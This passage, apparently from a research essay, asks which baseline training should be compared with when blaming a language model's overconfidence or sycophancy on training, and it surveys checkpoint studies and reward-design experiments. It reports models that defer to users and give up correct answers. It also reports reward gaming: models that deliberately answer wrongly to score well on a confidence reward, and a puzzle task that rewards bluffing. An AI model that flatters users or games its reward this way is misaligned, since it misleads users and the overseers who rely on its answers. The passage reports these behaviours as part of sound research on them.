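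A baseline can be well defined without being practical. Vandenbroucke and colleagues criticise epidemiologists who consider only causes that people can change, and point out that doctors regarded high cholesterol as a cause of heart disease long before statins could treat it. Critics replied that this approach requires interventions to be well defined but not necessarily feasible. In their *Authors' Reply*, Broadbent, Vandenbroucke and Pearce (2016) agreed that feasibility was not a logical requirement, but argued that the approach left the notion of an intervention unclear. For language models, feasibility is mostly a matter of money. Few organisations can afford to train a large model twice, which limits who can check a claim about an alternative training but does not affect whether the claim is true.

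Epidemiologists have not settled the dispute. Eisenberg-Guyot, Kezios and colleagues (2025), in *Inconsistent consistency*, evaluated the well-defined intervention assumption in applied research. Hernán, on his university web page, gives the effect of obesity on mortality as an example of a question that isn't a good scientific one. *Estimating the causal effects of income on health* (2024) takes a more practical approach, suggesting that perhaps no exposure is consistent in the strictest sense and that researchers should therefore state which contrasts their estimates include. Someone making a claim about training can likewise state which alternatives the claim compares, without taking a side in the dispute.

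### Three families of baseline

Let D stand for everything the model read in training, including the example answers, and r for the reward it received. B(D, r) is then the success rate that a model trained in this way believes it has. For the actual assistant, B(D, r) is 95%, while its true success rate is 80%. To keep the example simple, assume that every alternative model is also right 80% of the time. The effect of training relative to a baseline is

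effect = B(D, r) − B(baseline)

The possible baselines fall into three families.

- **No fine-tuning.** The baseline is the base model, written B(base), which has seen neither example answers nor reward.
- **The same fine-tuning with another reward.** D stays the same and something else replaces r. The new reward may be neutral on the claim, written B(D, neutral). It may reward accuracy, written B(D, accuracy), or it may reward the opposite claim, written B(D, opposite), which here means favouring low estimates of the assistant's own success.
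- **The same reward with more or better data.** The reward r stays the same and D⁺ replaces D. For the assistant, D⁺ adds a record of which of its medical answers turned out to be right.

The following numbers are invented.

| Baseline | Belief | Effect | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| B(base) | 88% | 7 points | How much did fine-tuning as a whole raise the estimate? |
| B(D, neutral) | 90% | 5 points | How much did the raters' preference for confidence raise it? |
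| B(D, accuracy) | 81% | 14 points | How much lower would it be if the reward had favoured accuracy? |
| B(D⁺, r) | 82% | 13 points | How much lower would it be if the assistant had seen its record? |

Someone could calculate any of these differences correctly and report it as "the effect of training". The results differ because each alternative changes a different aspect of the training.

The neutral-reward model's estimate is two points higher than the base model's, so the two comparisons don't remove the same pressure. Those two points must come from some part of fine-tuning other than the raters' preference, perhaps example answers written in an assured tone. Dong, following the philosopher James Woodward, describes an ideal intervention as one that affects the outcome only through the variable under study. Skipping fine-tuning is far from ideal as a test of the raters' preference, because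 it also removes the example answers, and a real base model may not even respond to questions as an assistant does. The seven points measure the effect of fine-tuning as a whole.

Replacing the actual reward with a neutral one lowers the estimate by five points, which is the harm done by the raters. Replacing the neutral reward with one for accuracy lowers it by another nine, because that reward pushes the model towards the truth. The full 14-point difference therefore measures how far the actual training fell short of a better one. A developer deciding how to train the next version would want this figure, but in a study of the raters' taste for confidence it would overstate the effect.

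The table leaves out training with the opposite reward. Raters who preferred modesty might push the estimate below 80%, and the difference between the two models' estimates would then combine the effects of two distorting rewards. Such a comparison can show that a belief responds to reward, but not how much of the difference came from the reward the developer actually used. Højmark and colleagues made a similar comparison when they trained two copies of a model on documents that attributed opposite preferences to its grader.

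The assistant that saw its record was trained under the same pressure as the one that didn't, so the 13-point difference between them measures the effect of the missing record and doesn't directly measure the effect of the reward. We can't add these 13 points to the five from the neutral comparison, because the total of 18 would exceed the overestimate of 15. The sum is too large because the record and the neutral reward would partly correct the same error.

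Pearl distinguishes scientific questions from policy questions. He observes that researchers want to know the effect of smoking on cancer even though a government may be able to change only cigarette advertising. Smoking's effect is a biological fact that holds across societies, while the effect of advertising depends on how people in a particular society respond to it. The five-point figure fits a scientific question better because it isolates the raters' preference. The 14-point and 13-point figures fit policy questions better because they are based on what a developer might have done instead.

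Pearl also reports an objection from the philosopher Nancy Cartwright, who argues that policymakers need to know what would happen if a policy were really in place, including its side effects. If a developer paid doctors to check every answer, the doctors' preferences about tone and length would probably influence their judgments. The 14 points are the effect of switching to a reward for accuracy and changing nothing else, so hiring the doctors could have a larger or smaller effect.

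Each term in the formula also involves some randomness. Developers typically start training from random numbers and present the data in a random order. During training by reward, the model also samples its answers at random. Two runs with the same data and reward can therefore end in different beliefs, so B(D, r) has to be an average over repeated runs. In the appendix to *On well-defined hypothetical interventions in the potential outcomes framework*, VanderWeele (2018) allows for this by counting a hypothetical intervention as well defined if it leads, for each individual, to either a single outcome or a definite distribution of outcomes. The blog post *Epidemiologist Donna Spiegelman sez* (2026) reports Spiegelman's view that outcomes in the real world are random anyway, and that causal inference can mostly do without the assumption that they are fixed.

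For some claims, a probability is more useful than an average. Suppose 90% of runs with the actual reward produce an estimate above 92%, compared with 20% of runs with a neutral reward. The actual reward then raised the chance of such an estimate by 70 percentage points. But this particular assistant might still have produced an estimate above 92% with the neutral reward, because one in five neutral runs does.

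An average also describes a training method, while the complaint is usually about a single model. If the developer's method produced an average estimate of 92% and this assistant estimated 95%, the extra three points would be due to chance, and comparing averages would not explain them. In the running example, the assistant's belief and the average for its training are both 95%.

### Does one baseline have a better claim than the others?

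People who blame training for a model's false belief seldom say which alternative training they have in mind, yet they often understand one another. Perhaps some rule determines which alternative they mean.

The philosopher David Lewis explained counterfactual claims by comparing possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could have been. On his view, "without that reward, the assistant would have had a lower estimate" is true if its estimate is lower in the worlds that lack the reward but otherwise resemble ours most closely. Vandenbroucke and colleagues write that the meaning of the "if" statement dictates what happens in the absence of the cause. Lewis's rule excludes baselines where the developer skipped fine-tuning or where doctors checked every answer, because those worlds are very different from ours. A world with the same fine-tuning and neutral raters is much closer, which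 favours the five-point figure.

However, a preference for confidence comes in degrees, so raters who liked confidence 1% less would be a smaller change from the actual raters than neutral ones would. If we use the closest world as the baseline, "without that reward" leads to an assistant that believes about 94.9%, and the reward appears to have had almost no effect. To get neutral raters, we have to say "without any preference for confidence", which already specifies the baseline. Lewis accepted that similarity is vague and that context helps to settle which similarities count. But this means that the baseline depends on the speaker's purposes as well as on closeness.

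The alternative closest to the actual training can also be one that nobody is interested in. A regulator, for example, may want to know whether the developer should have paid doctors to check the answers. The relevant alternative is then training that rewards accuracy, even if it differs greatly from the actual training.

A different approach is to make the alternative part of the causal claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* describes three ways of doing so. One can add an alternative to the cause, an alternative to the effect, or both. Schaffer defends adding both in *Contrastive Causation* (2005), where causal claims take the form "c rather than C\* causes e rather than E\*". Here c is what happened and e its effect, while C\* and E\* are the alternatives to each. With the numbers of the running example, we can then give each claim a definite truth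 value:

- Rewarding confidence rather than staying neutral caused the assistant to believe 95% rather than 90%. This is true.
- Rewarding confidence rather than staying neutral caused the assistant to overrate itself rather than judge itself about right. This is false, because the neutral-reward model believes 90% and also overrates itself.
- Rewarding confidence rather than accuracy caused the assistant to overrate itself rather than judge itself about right. This is true, because the accuracy-rewarded model believes 81%.

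Two people may therefore disagree about whether the reward caused the overconfidence and both be right, if one is comparing it with training by neutral raters and the other with training by raters who checked the answers. The answer depends just as much on which effect is being explained. If the baseline is neutral raters, the reward explains why the estimate is 95% instead of 90%, but not why the assistant overrates itself.

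A contrast can itself be too vague. Northcott (2008) argues in *Causation and contrast classes* that causation is well defined only in "uniform" cases, where either all of the alternatives to the cause or none of them are suitably related to the alternative effects. For example, "rewarding confidence rather than using some other reward" covers both a neutral reward and one for accuracy. The assistant would have judged itself about right under one of these but not the other, so the claim has no definite truth value when the alternative effect is an accurate self-assessment. But its estimate would have been below 95% under either reward, so the claim is true when the alternative effect is any estimate below 95%. A speaker can therefore leave the baseline vague as long as every alternative they might mean would lead to the same verdict.

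Schaffer's view gives claims a clear meaning once they include a contrast, but it doesn't explain which contrast people have in mind when they leave it out. That might depend on what is normal. If a garden's plants die because nobody watered them, people blame the gardener, who would normally have watered them, and not the Queen, although the plants would also have lived if she had watered them.

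*Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) turns this idea into a rule. To test whether one event caused another, we should consider only alternatives that are more normal than what actually happened. In Halpern's example, a man usually leaves work at 5:30 and gets home at 6:00, but one day unusually bad traffic delays him until 6:10. Leaving at 5:20 might have got him home on time, but people blame the traffic because it was exceptional, whereas leaving at 5:30 was his routine. *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2012) describes the formal version, which adds a ranking of possible worlds by normality to the equations for how variables depend on one another.

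A rule like this is especially useful when the proposed cause is missing data. The assistant never saw its own record, but it also never saw many other texts that might have lowered its estimate, such as a thousand essays on the failures of medical software. Nobody would call each missing text a cause. If developers normally show a medical assistant its record, that norm explains why we single out the missing record as a cause.

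For rewards, whether the raters' preference counts as a cause of the assistant's belief depends on what "normal" means. If it means usual, a reward that favours confidence may be normal, judging by the reward models in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* and the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined. A neutral or truth-tracking reward would then be less normal than the actual one, so Halpern's rule would exclude it as an alternative, and the raters' preference would not count as a cause. If every other developer switched to careful raters, the same preference would become a cause, although nothing about the assistant or its training had changed. It is hard to accept that what caused this assistant's belief depends on what other developers do.

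"Normal" can also mean what is supposed to happen. Gardeners are supposed to water the plants even if most of them don't, and raters are supposed to reward good answers. On this reading, a reward that tracks the truth is the normal one, and the 14-point comparison applies. But if the developer hired the raters to judge whether answers were pleasant to read, and left accuracy to another part of the training, the raters did what they were supposed to do. Halpern and Hitchcock allow worlds to be unranked relative to one another, which may be the most accurate description when the usual reward and the proper one differ. In that case, a rule that admits only more normal alternatives excludes the truth-tracking reward, because an unranked alternative isn't more normal.

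In *Cause without Default* (2017), Schaffer and Thomas Blanchard also criticised the idea that causal models need defaults. Normality could still explain how listeners guess which contrast a speaker means, even if it doesn't help make the resulting claim true.

If no rule fixes the baseline, the speaker has to choose it, and causation then seems to depend on the speaker's interests. A developer defending its raters can report five points and a critic can report 14 for the same assistant. Philosophers who hold the traditional view that causation relates only a cause and an effect find this unacceptable. They think that, borderline cases aside, the reward either caused the belief or didn't, whatever anyone compares it with.

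The contrastive reply is that people's interests determine which question they ask but not the answer. Once the developer has named neutral raters as the baseline, there is a fact about what a model trained with them would believe. A critic who repeated the training with neutral raters would also get an average of 90%, even if they disliked the result. Halpern and Hitchcock take a similar view of causal models. They hold that for a given choice of variables, there is a correct description of how the variables depend on one another, which researchers could in principle test by intervening.

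The choice of variables is still open, and Halpern observes that disagreements about causes are often disagreements about the causal model. A causal model of a forest fire can't show that an unattended campfire was the cause if it has no variable for unattended campfires. Similarly, a developer who varies only the reward won't discover that the missing record made a difference, even if all their results are correct.

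The traditional view seems right about one kind of case. In the running example, the actual reward led to a higher estimate than either of the other two rewards, so people comparing those rewards can say "the reward raised the assistant's estimate" without further qualification. "The reward caused the assistant to overrate itself" does need qualification, because whether it is true depends on which of the two alternatives is the baseline. People can also criticise a choice of baseline without calling the resulting claim false. If a hospital asks whether better raters could have prevented the error and the developer replies that the raters added only five points, the number is correct, but the hospital needed to hear about the model that believes 81%.

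## What does the model before fine-tuning show?

The easiest baseline to check is the base model. Developers of open models often publish it alongside the finished assistant, so anyone can ask both the same questions without training a model. In the running example, fine-tuning as a whole added seven points to the base model's estimate of 88%. The true figure is 80%, so the estimate was already eight points too high before raters judged any answers.

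### Falsehoods that prediction favours

In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) distinguish two ways a base model can come to give a false answer. One is by learning too little from its training text. When they asked OpenAI's GPT-3 for 1241 × 123, it answered 14812 instead of 152,643 because it had not learned multiplication well enough. A model that learned the text better would make fewer such mistakes. The other is by producing an imitative falsehood, a false answer with a high likelihood on the model's training distribution, meaning that the kind of text it learned from often contains that answer. People often write that cracking your knuckles gives you arthritis, so a model that predicts human text well should give that claim a high probability, and GPT-3 did produce it.

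If this account is right, models that predict text better should produce more imitative falsehoods. Lin and colleagues wrote 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. The best model they tested was truthful on 58% of them, compared with 94% for a human participant. The largest models in each family were generally the least truthful. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 replied "You smash a mirror", and the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. The scoring counted empty answers as truthful, which helped small models, but larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version that didn't allow empty answers.

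The questions might have been hard for some other reason. For 437 of them, the researchers had discarded candidates that GPT-3 consistently got right, so they may have selected for odd wordings that confused it. To check, they changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia with the same form. Larger models did better on these control questions in every family. Paraphrasing the original questions changed the scores little, and scores also fell with size in a model family that hadn't been used to select the questions. Lin and colleagues conclude that wording doesn't explain most of the failures, though they find it harder to rule out weaknesses related to meaning.

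Pretraining is therefore a source of training pressure too. The next-word objective favours claims that people repeat often over claims they seldom write, whether or not they are true. A comparison with the base model removes the pressure from reward but not this pressure. Whether the resulting error counts as ignorance or as a motivated distortion depends on the training text. A model trained only on text that repeats the myth about knuckles lacked the evidence against it. If the text also included plenty of refutations, and the objective still favoured the myth because more people repeat it, the error looks more like a distortion, even though no rater was involved.

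### An early dispute about sycophancy

In 2022 and 2023, researchers disagreed about whether base models also tell users what they want to hear. Those models are now several generations old, but the dispute shows that the answer can depend heavily on what counts as a model before fine-tuning.

Ethan Perez and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, gave Anthropic's models a short biography of a user who stated an opinion, followed by a question with two possible answers. Large models strongly preferred the answer that matched the user's opinion. Models with zero steps of reward training, which the researchers described as pretrained only, showed this preference about as strongly as models trained for many steps. They called the result worrying but perhaps expected, since web text contains many conversations between people who agree.

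The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist found this hard to believe, because the prompt would give a base model no evidence that the "Assistant" was so agreeable. OpenAI's models gave a very different result on one of the question sets, about natural language processing research. In a quick first run, the base model davinci sided with the user 49% of the time (chance is 50%), while the fine-tuned text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 did so 95% and 93% of the time. A more careful rerun in 2023 put davinci at 53.7%. The first run complicates the idea that fine-tuning was to blame, because text-davinci-001, which OpenAI made by the same type of fine-tuning as text-davinci-002, agreed with the user only 60% of the time. Nostalgebraist suspected that the human feedback data might have differed.

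Readers proposed several explanations for the conflict with Anthropic's result. Perez wondered whether the two analyses used different statistics, but recalculating with his statistic made almost no difference. The rerun had also left a phrase out of the prompt, but restoring it moved davinci only to 56.7%.

Another commenter suggested that the zero-step model was not a base model. In earlier work, Anthropic had trained models, before any reward training, to behave as if their prompt began with fourteen conversations featuring a polite and helpful assistant. A model trained this way would have received no reward but would already have learned to act as an assistant, so its agreeableness would be much less surprising. Perez had said, however, that the paper used no such training. If so, the commenter was wrong about this model, but right that "no reward" and "no fine-tuning" are different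 baselines.

The companies' base models had also learned from different text, and the prompts presented each question as a dialogue between a human and an assistant. How a base model continues such a dialogue depends on the dialogues in its training data, so two models could differ greatly on this test even if neither had been trained on human ratings.

### Open models, stage by stage

Some developers now publish checkpoints, saved versions of a model from successive stages of training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) used them in *Don't Blame The Preferences* to repeat Perez and colleagues' test on three small open models. The table shows the percentage of answers that sided with the user. Preference training here means training on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer.

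| Model | Base | After example answers | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |

All three base models side with the user well above chance but much less often than the finished assistants, so both sides of the old dispute were partly right about models like these. Yang and colleagues argue that preference training is not the main cause of sycophancy, because most of it is already present before that training. They are right about preference training, but their figures don't rule out reward training in general as the main cause. OLMo 3's largest increase, 11.7 points, came in a final stage that rewards answers a program can check. Almost two thirds of its rise from the base model to the final one came after the training on example answers.

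A single percentage can also hide how a model changed. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, asked 13 checkpoints from five lineages multiple-choice questions with and without a suggestion such as "I think the answer is B". They measured how firmly a model held its own answer, and how far the suggestion moved it:

lead = log p(own answer) − log p(suggested answer)

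push = lead without the suggestion − lead with the suggestion

The model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original lead. Suppose the same suggestion has a push of 1.5 on a base model with a lead of 1 and on an assistant with a lead of 4. The base model may switch and the assistant won't, although the suggestion moved them equally. Fine-tuning multiplied the typical lead by two to twenty, while accuracy on most of the question sets changed by only a few points. Someone who counted changed answers would therefore have concluded that fine-tuning made these models less sycophantic.

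Every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt, as measured by push, and ranked the sources of those claims in much the same order as the assistants later made from it. Part of this deference is shallow. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" doesn't endorse any answer, but it had between half and all of the effect of a professor's recommendation.

Yao and colleagues got a different result when they let the model answer and then objected, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." With few exceptions, the base models they could test gave up at most a fifth of their correct answers, even among those they held least firmly. The released assistants gave up more than half of their loosely held correct answers. They conclude that deferring to a claim in the prompt comes from pretraining, and that backing down in conversation comes from fine-tuning. This explains why studies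 of different behaviours reached different conclusions about base models, but not why Perez and nostalgebraist got conflicting results, since both measured agreement with an opinion in the prompt.

Some tests, however, have found that base models back down in conversation. In another test by Yang and colleagues, users disputed correct answers with increasingly elaborate rebuttals, some of which cited sources. All three base models abandoned correct answers more often than the finished assistants did. For OLMo 3, the rates were 78.4% for the base model and 67.9% for the assistant. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages and found that in most lineages models already backed down before fine-tuning. However, Huang and Cai wrote the first answer themselves and inserted it as if the model had given it. Each of these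 answers judged an action morally wrong or acceptable. A model may give up such a verdict more easily than a correct answer of its own, although Huang and Cai subtracted the rate at which models changed the verdict after a neutral remark.

### Whose belief is it?

A base model continues documents, and different documents contain conflicting claims. It will write praise for medical AI when continuing a sales brochure and express doubt when continuing a sceptical editorial. People mostly agree with the previous speaker on some websites and mostly argue on others, so the same base model can look sycophantic or contrary depending on which site the prompt resembles. Lin and colleagues also found that GPT-3's truthfulness changed significantly with the prompt.

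If a belief is what a model treats as true across contexts, a base model may well believe that Paris is in France, because writers of almost every kind of document assume it. Its estimate of how accurate medical AI is varies more across contexts. The 88% in the running example must therefore be either an average over many prompts or the result of one prompt, which whoever makes the comparison should name. Beliefs about the model itself are even harder to compare. A base model has not learned to speak as an assistant, so when it completes the sentence "My answers are right … of the time", it is predicting what some speaker would write. The seven-point difference may partly reflect a change of subject, from AI systems in general to this assistant.

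Looking inside the model doesn't remove this difficulty. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) found that directions for traits such as sycophancy formed in OLMo 3's activations within the first 0.22% of pretraining and could still steer the finished assistant. But a model needs some representation of sycophancy to predict what a flatterer will write next, so finding one doesn't show that the model flatters people when the text doesn't call for it.

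Base models also answer questions badly, and poor answers can hide what the models represent, as Laubrock found with negated sentences. One of the base models that Yao and colleagues tested stopped answering with a letter in the second turn, so they had to leave it out of the conversational results. When Yang and colleagues asked for open-ended advice, some base models gave malformed responses, and the researchers recalculated the scores from the coherent ones. This is sensible, but the base model's score then covers only some of the questions, perhaps the easier ones, while the assistant's covers nearly all of them. Prompt format seems to be a smaller problem, at least for multiple-choice questions. Yao and colleagues ran base models with assistant formatting and assistants without it, and found that the format neither created nor removed the behaviour.

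In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave five base models and their assistant versions questions containing a misleading cue, such as a suggested answer or wrongly labelled examples. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B switched from the right answer to the cued one only 11 times, compared with about 5,950 times for the assistant version. These counts include only questions that a model answered correctly without the cue, so if the base model handled the prompts badly, it had fewer chances to switch and the counts exaggerate the difference.

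The researchers then gave each base model the prompts on which its assistant had given way or held out, and checked whether a probe could use the base model's activations to tell the two groups apart. The probe might only be detecting harder questions, on which the assistant might give way more often, so they repeated the check with the cue removed. Averaged over the four base models that rarely switched, the probe scored 0.70 with a suggested answer in the prompt and 0.54 without it, where 0.5 is chance. For the other kinds of cue, the difference was only about 0.03. So these base models seldom acted on a suggestion, but their activations already contained some information about whether it would sway the assistant.

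### Where does pretraining end?

The fifth base model in that study, Qwen2.5 7B, behaved quite differently. It switched to the cued answer 5,580 times, more often than its assistant version, which did so about 3,680 times. Gupta and colleagues point to a possible reason in the developer's report. Earlier Qwen assistants helped filter the pretraining text and wrote some of it. The base model could have picked up an assistant's habits from that text, though comparing finished models can't test this explanation.

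Evidence from OLMo 3 7B is more direct. Late in pretraining, developers often switch to a smaller, carefully selected mixture of text, a stage known as mid-training. Huang and Cai measured how much more an opposing opinion from the user raised the chance that the model would abandon its inserted verdict than a neutral remark did. The difference was 0.24 at the end of the first stage of pretraining and reached 0.59 within 2,000 steps of mid-training, when material written as instructions and responses entered the mixture. The developer's "base" model comes after this stage, so anyone who uses it as a baseline will find most of the yielding already there and may attribute it to ordinary web text.

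Instruction-style text doesn't always have this effect. The pretraining data for another model, Apertus 8B, also included such text, yet the same measure stayed low until developers trained the model on example answers, when it rose from 0.10 to 0.27. Huang and Cai caution that the data, the objective and the length of training all change between stages, so they can tell when a change happened but not which of the three caused it.

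Raters can also influence a model through other models. Yang and colleagues report that leading commercial models wrote a sizeable part of the example answers used to fine-tune the three models in their study. Those commercial models had already been through preference training, so human approval may have shaped the examples before anyone trained SmolLM3 or Tülu on them. If so, a rise at the example stage is partly an effect of reward given to a different model. As a first check, Yang and colleagues scored a collection of human preference data against the direction for sycophancy in each model's activations. It scored lower than the data from either fine-tuning stage, but this is weak evidence because the score describes the text and not what a model would learn from it. "Without reward" can thus mean that this model received none, or that no model whose writing it learned from received any.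 A recent base model may meet only the first condition.

### What a difference can establish

If the assistant holds a false belief that the base model doesn't, something in fine-tuning made a difference. It may not have been the reward, because fine-tuning also introduced the dialogue format and the example answers.

Comparing checkpoints between training stages helps show which stage caused a change. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) challenged models' correct answers to factual questions. OLMo 3 7B gave up its correct answers 12% of the time after training on example answers and 32% of the time after preference training. For Tülu 3 8B, preference training slightly lowered the rate. The results also depend on the test. Yang and colleagues used elaborate rebuttals and found that the same stage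 of OLMo 3's training added only 3.3 points.

Even neighbouring training stages differ in their prompts, answers and preferences all at once. Blank and colleagues separated these by retraining. They trained an assistant on pairs of answers in which a large model had written the preferred answer and a small model the rejected one, and the assistant gave way 35% of the time. When they reversed the labels and changed nothing else, the rate fell to 0.6%, a difference that no test of the base model could have revealed.

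An error that the base model already makes is firmer evidence, because fine-tuning cannot have introduced it, though later reward may have kept it in place. This holds only if the base model and the assistant make the same error. Huang and Cai found that the average amount of yielding to pressure often changed little between a base model and its assistant, with a median change of 0.11 in either direction. But the questions on which pressure moved the base model most did little to predict which ones would move the assistant. After they accounted for how each model answered without pressure, using the base model's pattern to predict the assistant's reduced the remaining error by a median of only 3%. Two models can be equally prone to error and still be wrong about different things, so a high rate of overconfidence in a base model wouldn't show that it overrated medical answers in particular.

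The absence of an error from the base model doesn't rule out pretraining as its cause either. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, studied biases in judgement and decision-making, such as accepting an argument because its conclusion is believable. On one measure of this bias, from −1 to 1, the base versions of OLMo and T5 both scored close to zero. After each had its usual fine-tuning, T5 scored 0.50 and OLMo −0.32. Testing the base models would have suggested that the fine-tuning data produced the difference.

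The researchers then fine-tuned each base model on the other's examples as well as its own, using three random seeds for each combination. Across 32 biases, models with the same pretraining resembled each other more than models with the same fine-tuning data. Pretraining had apparently left dispositions that tests of the base model did not reveal. These were biases in how models choose and reason, and nobody has shown that false beliefs follow the same pattern. If they do, a base model that correctly estimated its accuracy at 80% could still have been unusually prone to overrate itself once fine-tuned, and training with the same raters might have left another company's model with an estimate of 80%.

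## What does training with a different reward show?

A developer can separate the effect of the reward from the rest of fine-tuning by fine-tuning the same starting model twice, on the same questions and for the same number of steps, and changing only how the answers are scored. Testing the base model cannot separate the two. Of the possible baselines, the model trained with the different reward comes closest to what people seem to mean by "without the training pressure", because it removes the pressure without removing the rest of the training.

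Two copies of a model trained with different rewards will also learn from different text. In training by reward, a model learns from answers it has just produced, so once the rewards have made the copies differ, their answers differ too. This difference in text is part of the reward's effect. Chance also makes the copies differ, so each reward needs several training runs.

Replacing the raters' reward with a neutral one isolates the effect of their preference for confidence. A reward for accuracy also corrects errors that the raters did not cause, and a reversed reward tests only whether the belief responds to reward. If two copies of the model trained with opposite rewards both ended at 95%, it would be hard to attribute that figure to rewards of that kind and strength.

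### How reward reweights a model's answers

Shapira and colleagues calculate how far a given reward moves a given model. They apply the reweighting formula introduced earlier, old probability × e^(β × reward) ÷ Z, to a conversation in which the user has stated a false belief. Some of the model's possible answers agree with the user and the rest correct the mistake. Three quantities describe the situation before training:

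- p is the starting model's probability of agreeing.
- m1 is the average of e^(β × reward) over the agreeing answers, weighted by how often the starting model gives each one.
- m0 is the same average over the correcting answers.

Adding up the new probabilities of all the agreeing answers gives p × m1 ÷ Z. The correcting answers get (1 − p) × m0 ÷ Z. These two must sum to one, so Z = p × m1 + (1 − p) × m0. The change in the probability of agreeing is then

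shift = p × m1 ÷ Z − p = p(m1 − Z) ÷ Z = p(1 − p)(m1 − m0) ÷ Z

The last step holds because m1 − Z equals (1 − p)(m1 − m0).

The sign of m1 − m0 gives the direction of the change, so agreement becomes more common if agreeing answers have the higher average reward. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the starting model agrees half the time and zero when it always or never agrees.

If every agreeing answer gets a reward of 1, every correction gets 0, and β is 2, then m1 is e² (about 7.39) and m0 is 1.

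| Agreement before training | Z | Agreement after training | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.06 | 6.9% | 5.9 points |
| 30% | 2.92 | 76.0% | 46.0 points |
| 90% | 6.75 | 98.5% | 8.5 points |

In every row, the reward and the strength of training are the same, and the odds of agreeing grow by a factor of 7.39. After training, the first model still corrects the user more than nine times in ten, but the second goes from usually correcting the user to usually agreeing. A description of how a reward changes a model's answers is therefore incomplete without specifying the starting model.

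If m1 and m0 are equal, the shift is zero. In this idealised setting, a neutral reward does not change the rate of agreement, so comparing the trained model with its starting point gives the same result as comparing it with a neutrally rewarded copy.

However, two groups of answers can have equal averages of e^(β × reward) but different average rewards. Shapira and colleagues construct a case where this difference matters. As a numerical example, suppose every agreeing answer earns 1, nine in ten corrections earn 0, and the tenth earns 5. Corrections earn only 0.5 on average, and with weak training (β = 0.1) agreement becomes more common. With stronger training (β = 1) it becomes less common, because the exponential magnifies the effect of the rare high-scoring correction. The same reward can therefore make agreement more or less common, depending on how hard the developer trains on it.

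Shapira and colleagues tested whether public reward models give higher scores to responses that agree with the user. They used prompts in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes an answer the model has given. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses with an instruction to support the user and 64 with an instruction to put accuracy first, then scored them all. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The instructions may have changed the tone as well as the content, so part of this gap could come from reward models giving higher scores to encouraging prose.

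They then tested whether the gap predicts behaviour. They had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers per prompt grew, agreement with the user's mistake rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. A reward-trained version of the model was also more sycophantic than the version it started from, but that comparison didn't include a copy trained with a neutral reward.

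The selection experiment also illustrates why the formula describes answers and not beliefs. Picking the best of several answers changes nothing inside the model, so any beliefs it has stay the same even though the false answers become more common.

Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that sycophancy will be greater when the person who asked the question rates the answers, since someone with a misconception may prefer the answer that shares it. A developer could test this by training one reward model on ratings from the people who asked and another on ratings from strangers, keeping the questions and answers the same.

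### Paying for stated confidence

The experiments closest to the medical assistant are in Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. They trained models to answer mathematics and reading comprehension questions and to state a confidence, c, between 0 and 1. Across runs, they varied the formula that computed the reward from the answer and the confidence.

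One reward formula gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever the model's stated confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) proposed adding a term for accurate confidence, known as the Brier score. With c as the stated confidence, this second formula gives 1 − (1 − c)² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one. If a model is right 80% of the time, the first formula gives it 0.8 on average whether it states 95% or 80% confidence. The second gives it about 0.62 on average if it states 95% and 0.64 if it states 80%. The reward lost is the square of the error in confidence, here 0.15², or about 0.02.

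Tan and colleagues ranked their formulas by the confidence each should produce in a model, from most overconfident to most underconfident, with the formula that ignores confidence at the overconfident end. The trained models tended to follow this order. A neutral reward does not make a model overconfident, but it also does not push an already overconfident model to change. Tan and colleagues note that earlier work had found pretrained models overconfident. This fits the invented figures for the medical assistant, whose confidence is 90% after neutral training and 81% after training for accuracy.

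Rewarding accurate confidence can also make a model's answers worse. If a developer rewards only the Brier score, a model that is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence scores −0.16 on average. The model would score higher, nearly zero, if it deliberately gave a wrong answer and reported almost no confidence in it. Tan and colleagues showed that models trained with rewards of this type can learn to do this on some questions in practical datasets. The running example assumes that every version of the assistant is right 80% of the time, but that assumption would fail with a badly designed accuracy reward. The assistant's estimate of its own accuracy might then become correct partly because its answers had become worse.

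In all these runs, the reward depended on the model's stated confidence. A copy that learned to say 80% may have revised its view of itself, or it may have learned which numbers earn a higher reward.

### A checker and a lottery

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, compared two reward schemes that gave the same average reward at the start of training, and also looked inside the trained models. They gave a small model logic puzzles, each with facts, rules and a goal, and asked whether the goal follows from the facts. The model always received some reward for answering "derivable", even without a proof. It received a larger reward for "underivable", but only if it also listed everything that does follow and a program accepted the list. So when the goal does not follow, bluffing with "derivable" is a safer way to get a reward than answering honestly.

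The control rewarded the honest answer at random, regardless of what the model listed. The probability of reward equaled the fraction of the starting model's lists that had been correct. Both rewards therefore had the same average value at first, but only the checker's reward increased as the lists improved.

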